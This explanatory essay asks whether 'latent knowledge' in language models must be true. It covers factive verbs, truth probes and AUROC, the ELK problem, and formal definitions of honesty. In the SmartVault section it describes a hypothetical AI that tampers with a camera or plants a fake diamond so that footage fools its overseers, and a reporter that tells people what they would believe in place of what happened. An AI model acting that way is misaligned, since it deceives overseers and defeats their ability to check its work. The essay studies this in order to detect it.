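# Does "latent knowledge" in language models have to be true?

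## Knowledge, belief and how truth probes work

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It may answer a question wrongly even though its internal state, while it processes the question, contains a good indication of the right answer. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, call such information the model's latent knowledge. One of their main tools for reading it is the truth probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the vectors of numbers the model computes while it processes text) to label a statement true or false.

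In ordinary English and nearly all of philosophy, nobody can know a falsehood. But models are often wrong, and it is unclear whether "latent knowledge" includes misconceptions they absorbed from their training text. On one view, only truths count. On another, whatever the model believes counts. On a third, probes detect neither knowledge nor belief. Comparing these views requires some vocabulary from philosophy and linguistics and a fairly exact understanding of how people build probes.

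### Knowing and believing

Ana can know that the train has left only if it has left, but she can think so while it is still standing at the platform. Verbs like "know" are factive, meaning that they can have only a truth as their object. "Think" and "believe" are non-factive because their object can be false. Linguists call the underlying property veridicality. An operator F that applies to sentences is veridical if Fp entails p for every sentence p, meaning that p is true whenever Fp is true. "Ana knows that" is therefore veridical, while "Ana believes that" is not, even if most of her beliefs are true.

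When philosophers call a verb factive, they usually mean only this entailment. The philosophy blog post *Factive verbs and factive mental states* explains that linguists also require a factive verb to presuppose the truth of its object. A presupposition is information that a speaker takes for granted, and it typically remains when the sentence is turned into a denial or a question. Someone who says "Ana doesn't know that the train has left" still conveys that the train has left, as does someone who asks "Does Ana know that the train has left?" or begins "If Ana knows that the train has left...". A plain entailment doesn't remain in this way. "Ana is right that the train has left" entails that it has left, but the question "Is Ana right that the train has left?" doesn't convey whether it has.

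The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) includes a definition that makes the negation test exact. A sentence presupposes p if p is true whenever either the sentence or its negation is true. With only two truth values, p would then be true in every case, because either the sentence or its negation is always true. The philosopher P. F. Strawson avoided that result by allowing a sentence to have no truth value when its presupposition fails. In conversation, the presupposition of "doesn't know that p" is also easier to cancel than the entailment of "knows that p". In 2008 the American general Dan McNeill said of the Taliban's leader, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", and nobody would have taken him to mean that Omar was alive. But it is a contradiction to say that Ana knows the train has left and that it has not left.

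Rumfitt (1998), in *Presupposition*, gives the example that accepting or denying "Fred knows that the earth moves" ordinarily means accepting that the earth moves. In the same way, a researcher who writes that a model "does not know that" some claim holds has endorsed the claim. But English speakers can say that someone knows *whether* a camera is working, or *what* is behind a wall, without having a view on the matter themselves. "Believe" has no such construction, which may be one reason why people readily use the word "knowledge" when they want information from a model that they do not have. "Is right that" is a more cautious phrase, because speakers also apply it to things without minds. They can say that a report is right that a governor took bribes, although it would be odd to say that the report knows it.

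A few philosophers deny that "know" is factive. Many people expected Hillary Clinton to win the 2016 US presidential election, and one might loosely say that they "knew" she would win, even though she lost. Hazlett argued from such usage in 2010 that "know" can apply to something false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), most epistemologists treat these sentences as exaggeration.

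Philosophers usually treat truth as one of several conditions for knowledge. In the traditional analysis, S knows that p when p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing it. The third condition excludes lucky guesses, such as when someone is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does. Even the three conditions together seem not to be enough. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, described travellers who see a mirage on a hot day and take it for water. When they reach the spot, they find water there under a rock. Their belief was true and they had a reason for it, but it was true only by luck. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier, and no repair of the analysis has won wide acceptance. Some epistemologists also recognise a weaker sense of "know" that requires true belief but not justification,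 as when a teacher asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria.

### Two senses of "latent"

"Latent" can mean that information is present in a model's activations but does not reach its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this. For each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book, it collects many candidate answers and pairs the correct ones with the incorrect ones. It defines the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives to the words of an answer, or internal, from a linear classifier that reads the activations. A model has hidden knowledge when the internal score ranks answers better than any external score.

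The inside score ranked answers better in all three models tested, by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The definition requires truth and uses the ranking as a stand-in for belief, but it does not test for justification. It is therefore closest to the weaker sense of "know".

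*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses a different test, under which a model has latent knowledge of a biomedical term if at least one of 50 sampled answers gives the term's correct identifier. An answer that never appears in sampling, like the most deeply hidden ones in *Inside-Out*, would not count as latent.

In the other sense, information is latent because the person who asks cannot see it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people cannot check. Its example is a hypothetical model that predicts camera footage and "knows" that somebody has tampered with the camera, even though the footage does not show the tampering.

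The two senses of "latent" often coincide, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses both within a few paragraphs, but one can apply without the other. A researcher with the answer key to a quiz knows the answers even if the model never expresses them. A model might also record a faulty camera in a log that nobody opens. It has then expressed the information, but the person watching the screen still lacks it. Neither sense depends on truth. A model's activations can contain a mistaken view that the model doesn't express, and an observer can miss it as easily as a correct one, so the word "latent" doesn't help us decide whether "knowledge" is the right word to follow it.

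### Building a truth probe

The most common truth probes are supervised, which means researchers train them on correctly labeled examples. (Unsupervised methods such as contrast-consistent search, or CCS, don't use labels.) Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, assembled simple true and false statements that later researchers have reused. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, built on some of those statements, and their procedure illustrates each step of supervised probing.

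They began with 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They labeled each true sentence 1 and each false sentence 0. These labels are based on geographical facts, not on the model's output. They used 1,116 sentences for training and the other 478 for testing.

Next they ran each sentence through a model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 32 layers, each of which computes a vector of 4,096 numbers at every token. The experimenter has to choose one layer and one token. For the token, Poulis and colleagues used the full stop at the end of the sentence. The model processes text from left to right, so the vector at any token can reflect only the text up to that point, and only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. Each sentence thus becomes a single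 point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

They then subtracted the average of the training vectors from each vector and fitted a logistic regression to the result. If h is the centred vector of a sentence, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number in h, and w · h is the weighted sum. The function σ maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w, here over 1,000 small steps, so that p comes close to 1 for sentences labeled "true" and close to 0 for the rest. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark also tried a simpler method without any fitting, in which they subtracted the mean vector of the false statements from the mean vector of the true ones and used the difference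 as the direction.

Using a linear probe rather than a more complicated classifier limits how much the probe itself can contribute to the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) explains that a nonlinear classifier could reach high accuracy by learning an intricate boundary that corresponds to no interpretable direction in the model. A linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary already separates the two groups of activations.

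The test uses the sentences that the probe has not seen. Poulis and colleagues report the result as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one:

AUROC = Pr[score(true statement) > score(false statement)].

Suppose a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but scores the false statements higher. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on plain city sentences in layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on plain sentences but had AUROCs near 0 on sentences with "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

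The result depends on the layer, so experimenters usually repeat the procedure at many layers. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), accuracy peaks in the middle layers. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* chooses a layer by cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. No single layer suits every task. Poulis and colleagues found that probes separate true from false sentences about cities early in the network, but true from false arithmetic only much later.

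### Where truth and belief come apart

Marks and Tegmark describe the aim of such work as determining whether a model *believes* a statement to be true. However, the probe is trained on labels that record whether the statement *is* true. An ideal truth reader would report whether a statement is true, while an ideal belief reader would report whether the model takes it to be true. The capital of Australia is Canberra, though many people think it is Sydney, and this example gives four cases for comparing the two readers.

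| | The model takes it to be true | The model takes it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| **True statement:** "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | The model is right. Truth reader: true. Belief reader: true. | The model is mistaken. Truth reader: true. Belief reader: false. |
| **False statement:** "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | The model is mistaken. Truth reader: false. Belief reader: true. | The model is right. Truth reader: false. Belief reader: false. |

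The table simplifies, since a model may have no settled view of a statement. It shows that the two instruments' readings differ only in the two cells where the model is mistaken. If a model is wrong about a share m of the statements in a test, a flawless belief reader will match the ground-truth labels on a share 1 − m. With 20 mistakes in 1,000 statements, it scores 98%, and in practice few people could tell it from a slightly noisy truth reader.

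High scores on easy statements are therefore weak evidence about whether a probe tracks truth or the model's beliefs. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models were very likely to understand, so that they could study how a model represents truth separately from how much it knows. This suited their purpose, but they acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish truth from a closely related feature such as "commonly believed". Poulis and colleagues warn more broadly that a probe may track any feature that correlates with the label. To tell whether a probe tracks truth or belief, an experimenter needs statements that the model gets wrong, along with evidence independent of the probe that the model believes the false ones.

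## The view that latent knowledge has to be true

The factive reading of "latent knowledge", on which such knowledge must be true, starts from the purpose of the research, which is to pass facts from AI systems that have them to people who lack them. Suppose an overseer asks a system whether somebody has tampered with a camera. If the system is mistaken, no method of reading its activations can supply the fact, because the system does not have it. The overseer would learn only what the system represents as true, which may help an engineer repair the model but does not establish whether somebody tampered with the camera.

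Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, assume that the AI is knowledgeable and that people cannot trust its behaviour. A useful method must then give reliable answers where the overseer can rely on neither human experts nor the model's output. These assumptions make it natural to treat latent knowledge as true, because if the AI is right about the questions at issue, nobody has to choose between eliciting its beliefs and eliciting the truth.

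The same paper contains a remark that fits the factive reading less well. A method can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as its errors are decorrelated from theirs. Suppose a probe and a human annotator each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right about 94% of the time (64/68). If they always err on the same questions, their shared answers are still right only 80% of the time. A defender of the factive reading can point out that the whole gain consists of extra truths. Still, one in five of the probe's readings is false, and the overseer benefits from using the readings as evidence even though some of them are false.

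### Definitions and scores that require truth

Mallen and colleagues describe the aim of ELK as finding patterns in activations that "robustly track the true state of the world". Recent papers use almost the same words. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), a study of a video model, describes the field as looking for patterns that reliably track the truth, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* mentions the hypothesis that a model has internal features that track ground truth. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the problem differently in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, as training an AI to report its beliefs honestly.

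"Track" is a looser word than "know". A thermometer tracks the temperature even if it is sometimes off by a degree. Similarly, a pattern in a model's activations can track the truth over thousands of statements while giving the wrong reading on some of them. These descriptions therefore require the pattern's readings to be true in general, but not in every case.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, give a definition that leaves no such room. Let x be a question, y* its correct answer, and h(x, y) the model's activations at some layer after it has processed the question followed by a candidate answer y. The model has latent knowledge of the fact if there is a layer and a linear function φ such that

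φ(h(x, y*)) > φ(h(x, y)) for every other candidate y,

and yet the model does not answer y* when someone asks it the question normally. A model that answers "Melbourne" when asked for Australia's capital, while its activations favour "Sydney", is concealing something, but under this definition it has no latent knowledge of the capital.

The definition depends on the answer key more than it seems to, because it lets φ vary from one question to the next. With four candidate answers and activations of 4,096 numbers, the four vectors will almost always be in general position, so for each answer there is some linear function that ranks it first. One function favours "Canberra" and another favours "Sydney". Taken literally, the definition implies that a model that answers wrongly nearly always has latent knowledge of the right answer, and only the answer key determines which function counts. Ordinary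 truth probes are more constrained, because researchers fit a single direction on many statements and test it on new ones.

Park and colleagues also use the correct answer in both of their main measures. Their Causal Knowledge Score for a direction v in the activations is the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answer rises as one adds a little of v:

CKS(v) = d/dα log P(y* | x), at α = 0, with h replaced by h + αv.

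They treat directions that score above a threshold as genuine knowledge. A direction that pushed the model just as strongly towards its own mistaken answer would typically get a negative score, so the method would discard it. The second measure, elicitation accuracy, is the share of questions on which the adjusted model gives y*. The paper credits the ELK problem to the wrong authors and its results deserve caution, but this way of scoring is common. Mallen and colleagues graded their probes by AUROC against ground truth, and Gekhman and colleagues had a language model judge each sampled answer against the reference answer.

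Scores of this kind can give substantial credit to a model with a misconception. Suppose the candidates for Australia's capital are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane, and a model's internal scores rank Sydney first and Canberra second. Canberra outranks three of the four wrong answers, so the measure in *Inside-Out* gives the model 0.75 for this fact. A model that scored the candidates at random would average 0.5. This is sensible on the factive reading, because the first model does contain more of the truth, but a reader can't tell from the 0.75 alone that the model ranks Sydney first.

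### Knowing as a state of mind

A measure that combines a model's activations with an answer key may seem to mix facts about the model with facts about the world. *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* reports that most epistemologists see knowledge itself as a similar composite of a mental part, the belief, and a non-mental part, the fact that makes the belief true. Williamson (2000) rejects this view in *A State of Mind*, the first chapter of *Knowledge and Its Limits*. He argues that knowing is a mental state in its own right and can't be built up from belief and other ingredients. This position is the core of knowledge-first epistemology.

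Regretting and remembering are factive too, since people can regret having missed a train only if they did miss it. He argues that it would be strange to count fearing and imagining as states of mind but not regretting and remembering. He proposes that knowing is the most general factive state of mind, the one a person is in whenever she sees, remembers or otherwise factively grasps that something is so. Knowledge can require truth without having truth as a component. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but being red isn't a combination of being coloured and some independent second ingredient. Every repair since Gettier has failed, which is what he would expect if knowledge had no such components. *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State* (2021) reviews philosophers' recent attempts to find counterexamples, either factive states without knowledge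 or knowledge without belief.

Williamson counts knowing as a mental state, but not believing truly. Everyone who knows that it is raining also believes it truly, but he treats that true belief as a combination of a belief and a fact about the weather. His theory therefore gives only limited support to the factive reading of probes. A score that compares activations with an answer key measures, at best, whether a model believes truly. To claim support from knowledge-first epistemology, a researcher would have to show that the model knows, which requires more than true belief.

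Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes another route to his view, which starts from telling things apart. To discriminate two rods by length is to come to know that their lengths differ. If the rods are equally long, nobody can discriminate them, although someone may wrongly think they have. Knowledge accounts for this because nobody can know that equal lengths differ, whereas rational belief doesn't, because someone with a faulty ruler could rationally believe it. Researchers similarly say that a model can tell true statements from false ones. A model that sorts statements confidently but wrongly has not told them apart, so this common description of a model's ability already requires truth.

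Nagel (2011), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, adds evidence from psychology. Psychologists who study how people understand one another routinely count knowledge as a mental state, while most philosophers do not. Nagel sides with the psychologists. She argues that children find it considerably harder to attribute mere belief than knowledge, and that the ability to track what others know seems to develop first. Butterfill (2013), in *What Does Knowledge Explain?*, accepts that knowledge may be a mental state but denies that Nagel has shown it to be prior to belief, partly because she uses the developmental findings selectively.

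Even if the order of development is still disputed, Nagel's account of why people attribute knowledge closely fits the overseer's situation. Nagel (2020) suggests that people track knowledge because they have to learn about the world and about other minds at the same time. An overseer is doing much the same when she credits a better-informed AI system with knowing what is behind a wall, without having a view herself. But in Nagel's example in *Factive verbs and factive mental states*, the person attributing knowledge can see that the other person has a clear view of the far side. An overseer usually has no comparable way to check that a language model is well placed to answer a given question.

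Critics object that a mental state should depend only on what is going on inside the person. In Williamson's own example, an assassin has killed Lincoln, but a well-informed citizen, N.N., has not yet heard. N.N. still reasonably believes that Lincoln is President, and nothing has changed in his head, but he no longer knows it. If knowing were a state of mind, a killing in a distant theatre would have changed N.N.'s state of mind without affecting him in any way.

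Williamson accepts this consequence. He argues that people can be in different mental states, even ordinary ones, without being able to detect the difference. A football supporter may sincerely think he doesn't care who wins, then discover from his disappointment that he had been hoping for one side. Nagel replies that the feeling that knowledge is wholly inside the knower is an illusion, similar to the feeling that a moving object is driven by an impetus inside it. People have this feeling about moving objects even though they take gravity into account, without noticing, when they catch a ball. These replies make it reasonable to call knowledge a mental state by giving up the idea that one could find it by examining only the knower's head.

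This philosophy is also hard to apply to language models. The verbs Williamson discusses typically take an animate subject, and Nagel holds that only a sentient being can know. So the philosophers who offer the most support for a truth requirement also offer the strongest reasons to doubt that a language model knows anything.

### Five definitions for language models

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five philosophical accounts of knowledge as conditions that a language model could meet. It also reports a survey of 105 people, about half philosophers and a third computer scientists, who rated each account from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). The table counts ratings of 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement.

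| Account | The model knows p when | Truth condition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p, believes whatever follows from p, and believes nothing that conflicts with p | Yes | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a rationale for p | Yes | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
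| Sui generis | the model includes p in its "knowledge bank" | No | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes p purely out of truthfulness | Yes | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive accuracy | the model probably meets the true-belief condition for p and for relevant consequences of p | Yes, through true belief | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

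Four of the five definitions require truth, although the formal appendix makes the count less clear by stating that the virtue operator is not veridical. The exception is the sui generis account, which Fierro and colleagues attribute to Williamson and describe as making the truth of p relative to the agent. The attribution is surprising, since Williamson states in *A State of Mind* that one knows p only if p is true. Fierro and colleagues do not recommend the account. They point out that if a model's knowledge bank is whatever it outputs, its knowledge is indistinguishable from its beliefs. They find traces of this usage in earlier work that used "model beliefs" and "models' internal knowledge" interchangeably.

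An example with Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows what the definitions require besides truth. The model correctly answered that platypuses are mammals, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the model fails the true-belief definition because its beliefs conflict. It passes the predictive definition because the rule that mammals don't lay eggs is right most of the time, and it passes the justified-belief definition because it could explain step by step why a platypus counts as a mammal. Most published tests of model knowledge are much less strict. In these tests, a model counts as knowing a fact from a database if it correctly completes a sentence about that fact.

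The survey is weaker evidence for the truth requirement than the table may suggest. Respondents read an imaginary scenario in which a scientist had established that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, then rated statements about what it is to know this. Because the scenario presents the claim as a fact, respondents never had to decide whether someone could know a falsehood. Their low ratings of the sui generis account may reflect other objections to it.

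The survey also asked whether language models have knowledge at present. Among philosophers, 54% answered no and 11% yes, while 31% of computer scientists answered no and 34% yes. More respondents in both groups said models could have knowledge in theory, with 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists answering yes.

### The same activations with and without knowledge

Language models can be in a situation much like N.N.'s, because they normally keep the same weights after training ends. Suppose that a model finished training in March, with good evidence that a certain bridge was open, and that someone enters the sentence "The bridge is open" on 1 July. The model computes the same activations, h, whether or not the bridge closed in June, because its training and input are the same in both cases. By the standard under which N.N. knew who was President the day before the assassination,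 the model knows that the bridge is open if it has stayed open, but not if it closed in June.

Any probe is a function f of the activations, so it returns the same value f(h) in both cases, even though the model has knowledge in only one of them. Therefore, no function of h alone can detect knowledge correctly in both. This holds whatever the form of f, including for nonlinear classifiers and probes that read every layer at once. If the factive reading is right, nobody can establish that a model has latent knowledge by examining its activations alone.

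The argument works only for facts that could have been otherwise, such as whether a bridge is open. The sum of 7 and 5 is 12 in every possible situation, so no change in the world could make a model wrong to take it to be 12, though a researcher still needs to know some arithmetic to recognise that the model is right. The argument also requires that the model receive no information about the difference. If the user had pasted in a notice of the closure, the activations would probably have differed, and a probe might have picked up the change.

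Williamson could reply that the model, if it has mental states at all, is in different ones in the two cases, even though its activations match. This would preserve the claim that knowledge is a mental state, but it wouldn't help the person using the probe, who still couldn't tell the case with knowledge from the case without it, because the probe detects only what the two cases share.

To establish knowledge, then, a researcher has to combine the activations with information about the world. In an experiment, the answer key provides that information. Mallen and colleagues explain that experiments on questions that defeat human experts aren't practical, because there would be no ground truth to measure progress against. But overseers want the method for those questions, and the best they can do there is reason from a track record. If a probe has been right on 98% of the questions that people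 could check, an overseer has some reason to trust it on the next one. People trust witnesses and instruments on similar grounds, and it would be unreasonable to demand certainty from a probe. The inference from questions people can check to questions they can't is only as good as the resemblance between the two, and Mallen and colleagues identify this step as the main difficulty of ELK.

The factive vocabulary has the opposite problem when a model lacks knowledge, because "does not know" covers different states. The essay *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* distinguishes several ways a person can fail to know a fact: believing something false, not representing the fact at all, or believing the truth by accident. A model that takes the closed bridge to be open and a model that has never encountered the bridge both fail to know that it is closed.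 Their activations could differ considerably, and so could the risk of relying on each model, since the first may confidently send a driver to the bridge.

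## The view that latent knowledge is whatever the model believes

On the non-factive reading, "latent knowledge" means whatever a model believes, whether or not it is true. For example, if a model finished training before a bridge closed and still believes the bridge is open, a method succeeds if it reports that belief. A probe could in principle detect the belief in the model's activations. The activations can't show whether the model knows the bridge is open, because that also depends on whether the bridge is actually open.

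This reading may seem to strain the word "knowledge", but it fits the original statement of the problem surprisingly well.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. But some actions would leave a convincing fake on the pedestal or interfere with the camera, and the footage would look as good as if the diamond were safe.

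Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering. It correctly predicts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a complicated series of events, and it could hardly do so without representing what happened to the camera. They put "knows" in quotation marks when they make this argument.

To get at this information, they add a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough that they are confident of the answer. To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows and probabilities show how some variables depend on others. The predictor's net might have a variable recording what is at each point in space. A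 person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack".

The goal is to train a direct translator, a reporter that finds the diamond's location, inside the robber's pack, in the predictor's variables and sets the person's variable to match. The worry is that training will produce a human simulator instead, which takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and infers what a person would conclude from them. When there is a good fake on the pedestal, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Both give the same answers to the training questions, which people can answer correctly, so they get the same score.

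The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the direct translator as "faithfully conveying what happened", which is accurate only while the predictor is right. Christiano and colleagues write that the direct translator fills in what the person *should* believe, while the human simulator fills in what the person *would* believe. "Should" could mean "should, given the facts" or "should, given what the predictor has inferred". The direct translator's design implies the second meaning, because the translator has only the predictor's variables to work from. *Prizes for ELK proposals* similarly describes direct translation as a map from one net to the other, where reality matters to the result only because both nets are supposed to reflect it.

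Christiano and colleagues accept this consequence. In one of their proposals, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. They note that the operator may think of a trick that fools even the AI, in which case the direct translator will also answer wrongly and be penalized in training. They still want the direct translator as their reporter.

Their formal statement of success has the same implication. It requires that the system not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer. A system that wrongly believes the diamond is safe, and says so, meets this condition.

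Other passages give truth a larger role. An appendix on the meaning of "knowledge" does not define the term and leaves the final decision to human judgment, but it lists features that together strongly suggest a system knew better than it answered. One is that something in the system's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation helps the system perform well. Another assumes that the better answer is the right one. A defender of the factive reading can fairly cite this list, but its purpose is to identify clear cases of a system concealing something, and the clearest are those in which what the system conceals is true. Christiano and colleagues also say that none of the features is necessary for knowledge.

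### Honesty without truth

The direct translator is meant to be honest, and honesty depends on what a speaker believes. Suppose Ana thinks the train has left and tells Ben so, but it is still at the platform. She has said something false without lying. If she instead tells him the train is still there, to make him run for nothing, she is lying even though what she says is true.

This distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because much of what it writes is not an assertion. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* discusses a model that completes a sentence about breaking a mirror with a remark about seven years of bad luck. The model's task is to predict how texts continue, and many texts about broken mirrors continue that way. The completion may therefore be a good prediction, but it is little evidence of whether the model believes the superstition. Anyone who equates latent knowledge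 with belief needs an account of belief that doesn't simply treat the model's output as its opinion.

Friedl and colleagues give such an account in mathematical terms. They formalise belief, representing a system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, and try to avoid taking a position on whether AI systems have minds. They keep the word "knowledge" but explain in a footnote that they use it in a common-sense way, since no philosophical theory of knowledge is universally accepted.

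Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score it receives. One diagram, the true model, describes how the environment really works. Another, the agent's subjective model, describes how the agent takes it to work. When somebody asks about a variable Y, such as the wind, the agent observes some information o and gives an answer y. The answer is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if

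Pr_agent(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_agent(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ,

where Pr_agent is the probability in the agent's subjective model. An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess, given what it has observed. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world, and whether it is honest depends on the agent's model and observations.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the definitions with an AI agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the agent learns of the fault, it should ignore that reading and rely on the other measurements, or on how windy it usually is. Suppose it then assigns a 50% chance to light wind, 30% to strong wind and 20% to calm. Its honest answer is "light wind", which is false if a gale is blowing. An agent that hasn't learned of the fault would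 honestly answer "no wind", which matches the gauge but is wrong about the weather.

The definition is narrower than the everyday idea of belief. Suppose an agent gives a 40% chance to sun, 35% to rain and 25% to fog. To be honest, it must answer "sunny" when asked what the weather is like, even though it thinks the weather probably isn't sunny. If someone asks whether the sun is shining, its best guess is "no". Friedl and colleagues chose best guesses over probabilities because language models usually make plain assertions in conversation. They acknowledge that someone could instead be asking for the agent's credence, and that honesty would then need a different definition.

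They also assume that the agent and the people asking divide the world into the same variables. Christiano and colleagues describe a case where this fails, in which an AI attributes flu to viruses while its overseers attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because the overseers use that word for whatever normally causes such outbreaks. If somebody poisoned the guests, the AI should say that miasma wasn't present. But the AI doesn't believe in miasma, so neither answer simply reports one of its beliefs. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside as philosophical and concentrate on questions with unambiguous answers.

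There are four possibilities for a yes-or-no question about the diamond. The table's last column applies Christiano and colleagues' condition that a system must not give an answer it knows to be worse than another.

| The system's answer | Truthful? | Honest? | Does the condition exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the system takes it to be true | Yes | Yes | No |
| True, but the system takes it to be false | Yes | No | No |
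| False, but the system takes it to be true | No | Yes | No |
| False, and the system takes it to be false | No | No | Yes, if the system knows better |

The condition allows accidental truths because "know" is factive, and nobody can know that the right answer is the worse one. Suppose a trick fools the predictor but not the people watching, and the reporter gives the answer those people would give. The owner hears the truth but learns nothing about what the predictor has concluded. The same reporter will mislead her when a trick fools the people instead. Friedl and colleagues' definition classifies the reporter's answer as dishonest in both situations, as we would want from a theory of eliciting beliefs.

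### When honest answers are also true

The two readings of "latent knowledge" differ in practice only when a system is mistaken. Friedl and colleagues identify two sources of mistakes, using the example of a football referee deciding whether a player is offside.

Two honest referees make wrong calls for different reasons. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. He trusts them, as he should, and about one call in a hundred is wrong. Nobody with only his information could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he is convinced that someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and rules the goal offside. He had all the information he needed and went wrong because his model of the situation was inaccurate.

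Removing both sources of error makes honest answers true. Friedl and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that, in suitable environments, if an agent is in a position to guess Y correctly, then above some level of capability its best guesses about Y are always correct. The honest ways of answering are then exactly the truthful ones.

"In a position to guess correctly" is a stronger condition than it sounds. For every set of observations that can occur, one value of Y must be the most likely in the true model, and that value must almost never be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the true model giving one value a probability of 1, so linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't meet the condition.

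Capability is measured by regret, the amount of expected score that an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The agent's regret has to stay below some small number δ, not only in familiar conditions but under every relevant change in how the environment behaves. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, on which this one builds, states that such an agent must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. It follows that, for the true value y,

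Pr_agent(Y = y | o) ≥ 1 − Cδ,

where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Once Cδ is below 1/2, the agent gives the true value a probability above 1/2. No other value can be as probable, so the honest answer is the true one. C grows with the number of variables that influence Y, which means that a more complicated environment generally demands a more capable agent.

The theorem also requires that the best policy change when the environment changes, since otherwise an agent could score well without a good model. The agent's answer must not affect anything that affects its score. This condition fits a quiz better than a conversation, where an answer may change what the user does next. Even when these conditions hold, the theorem covers only "almost all" environments.

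The theorem implies that it doesn't matter whether researchers say they are eliciting a system's beliefs or the truth when the system has enough information to settle a question and is capable enough to work out the answer. Greater capability can eventually correct a model's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because its training text contains ample evidence that the capital is Canberra. But however capable it becomes, a model that stopped learning in March can't work out what happened to a bridge in June unless somebody gives it newer information, so the two readings can still differ on facts of that kind.

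### Rewarding the truth to get honesty

Developers usually can't observe a system's beliefs, so they can't directly reward it for reporting them. They can reward true answers to questions they can check. Suppose an infallible video review checks a referee's calls after the match, and he earns 1 point for each correct call and 0 for each wrong one. His expected score for a call is the probability he gives to its being correct. Although the reward is for truth, his best policy is therefore to report honestly what he thinks most likely, even though he will sometimes be wrong. This helps explain why researchers can often move between seeking true answers and seeking honest ones without noticing.

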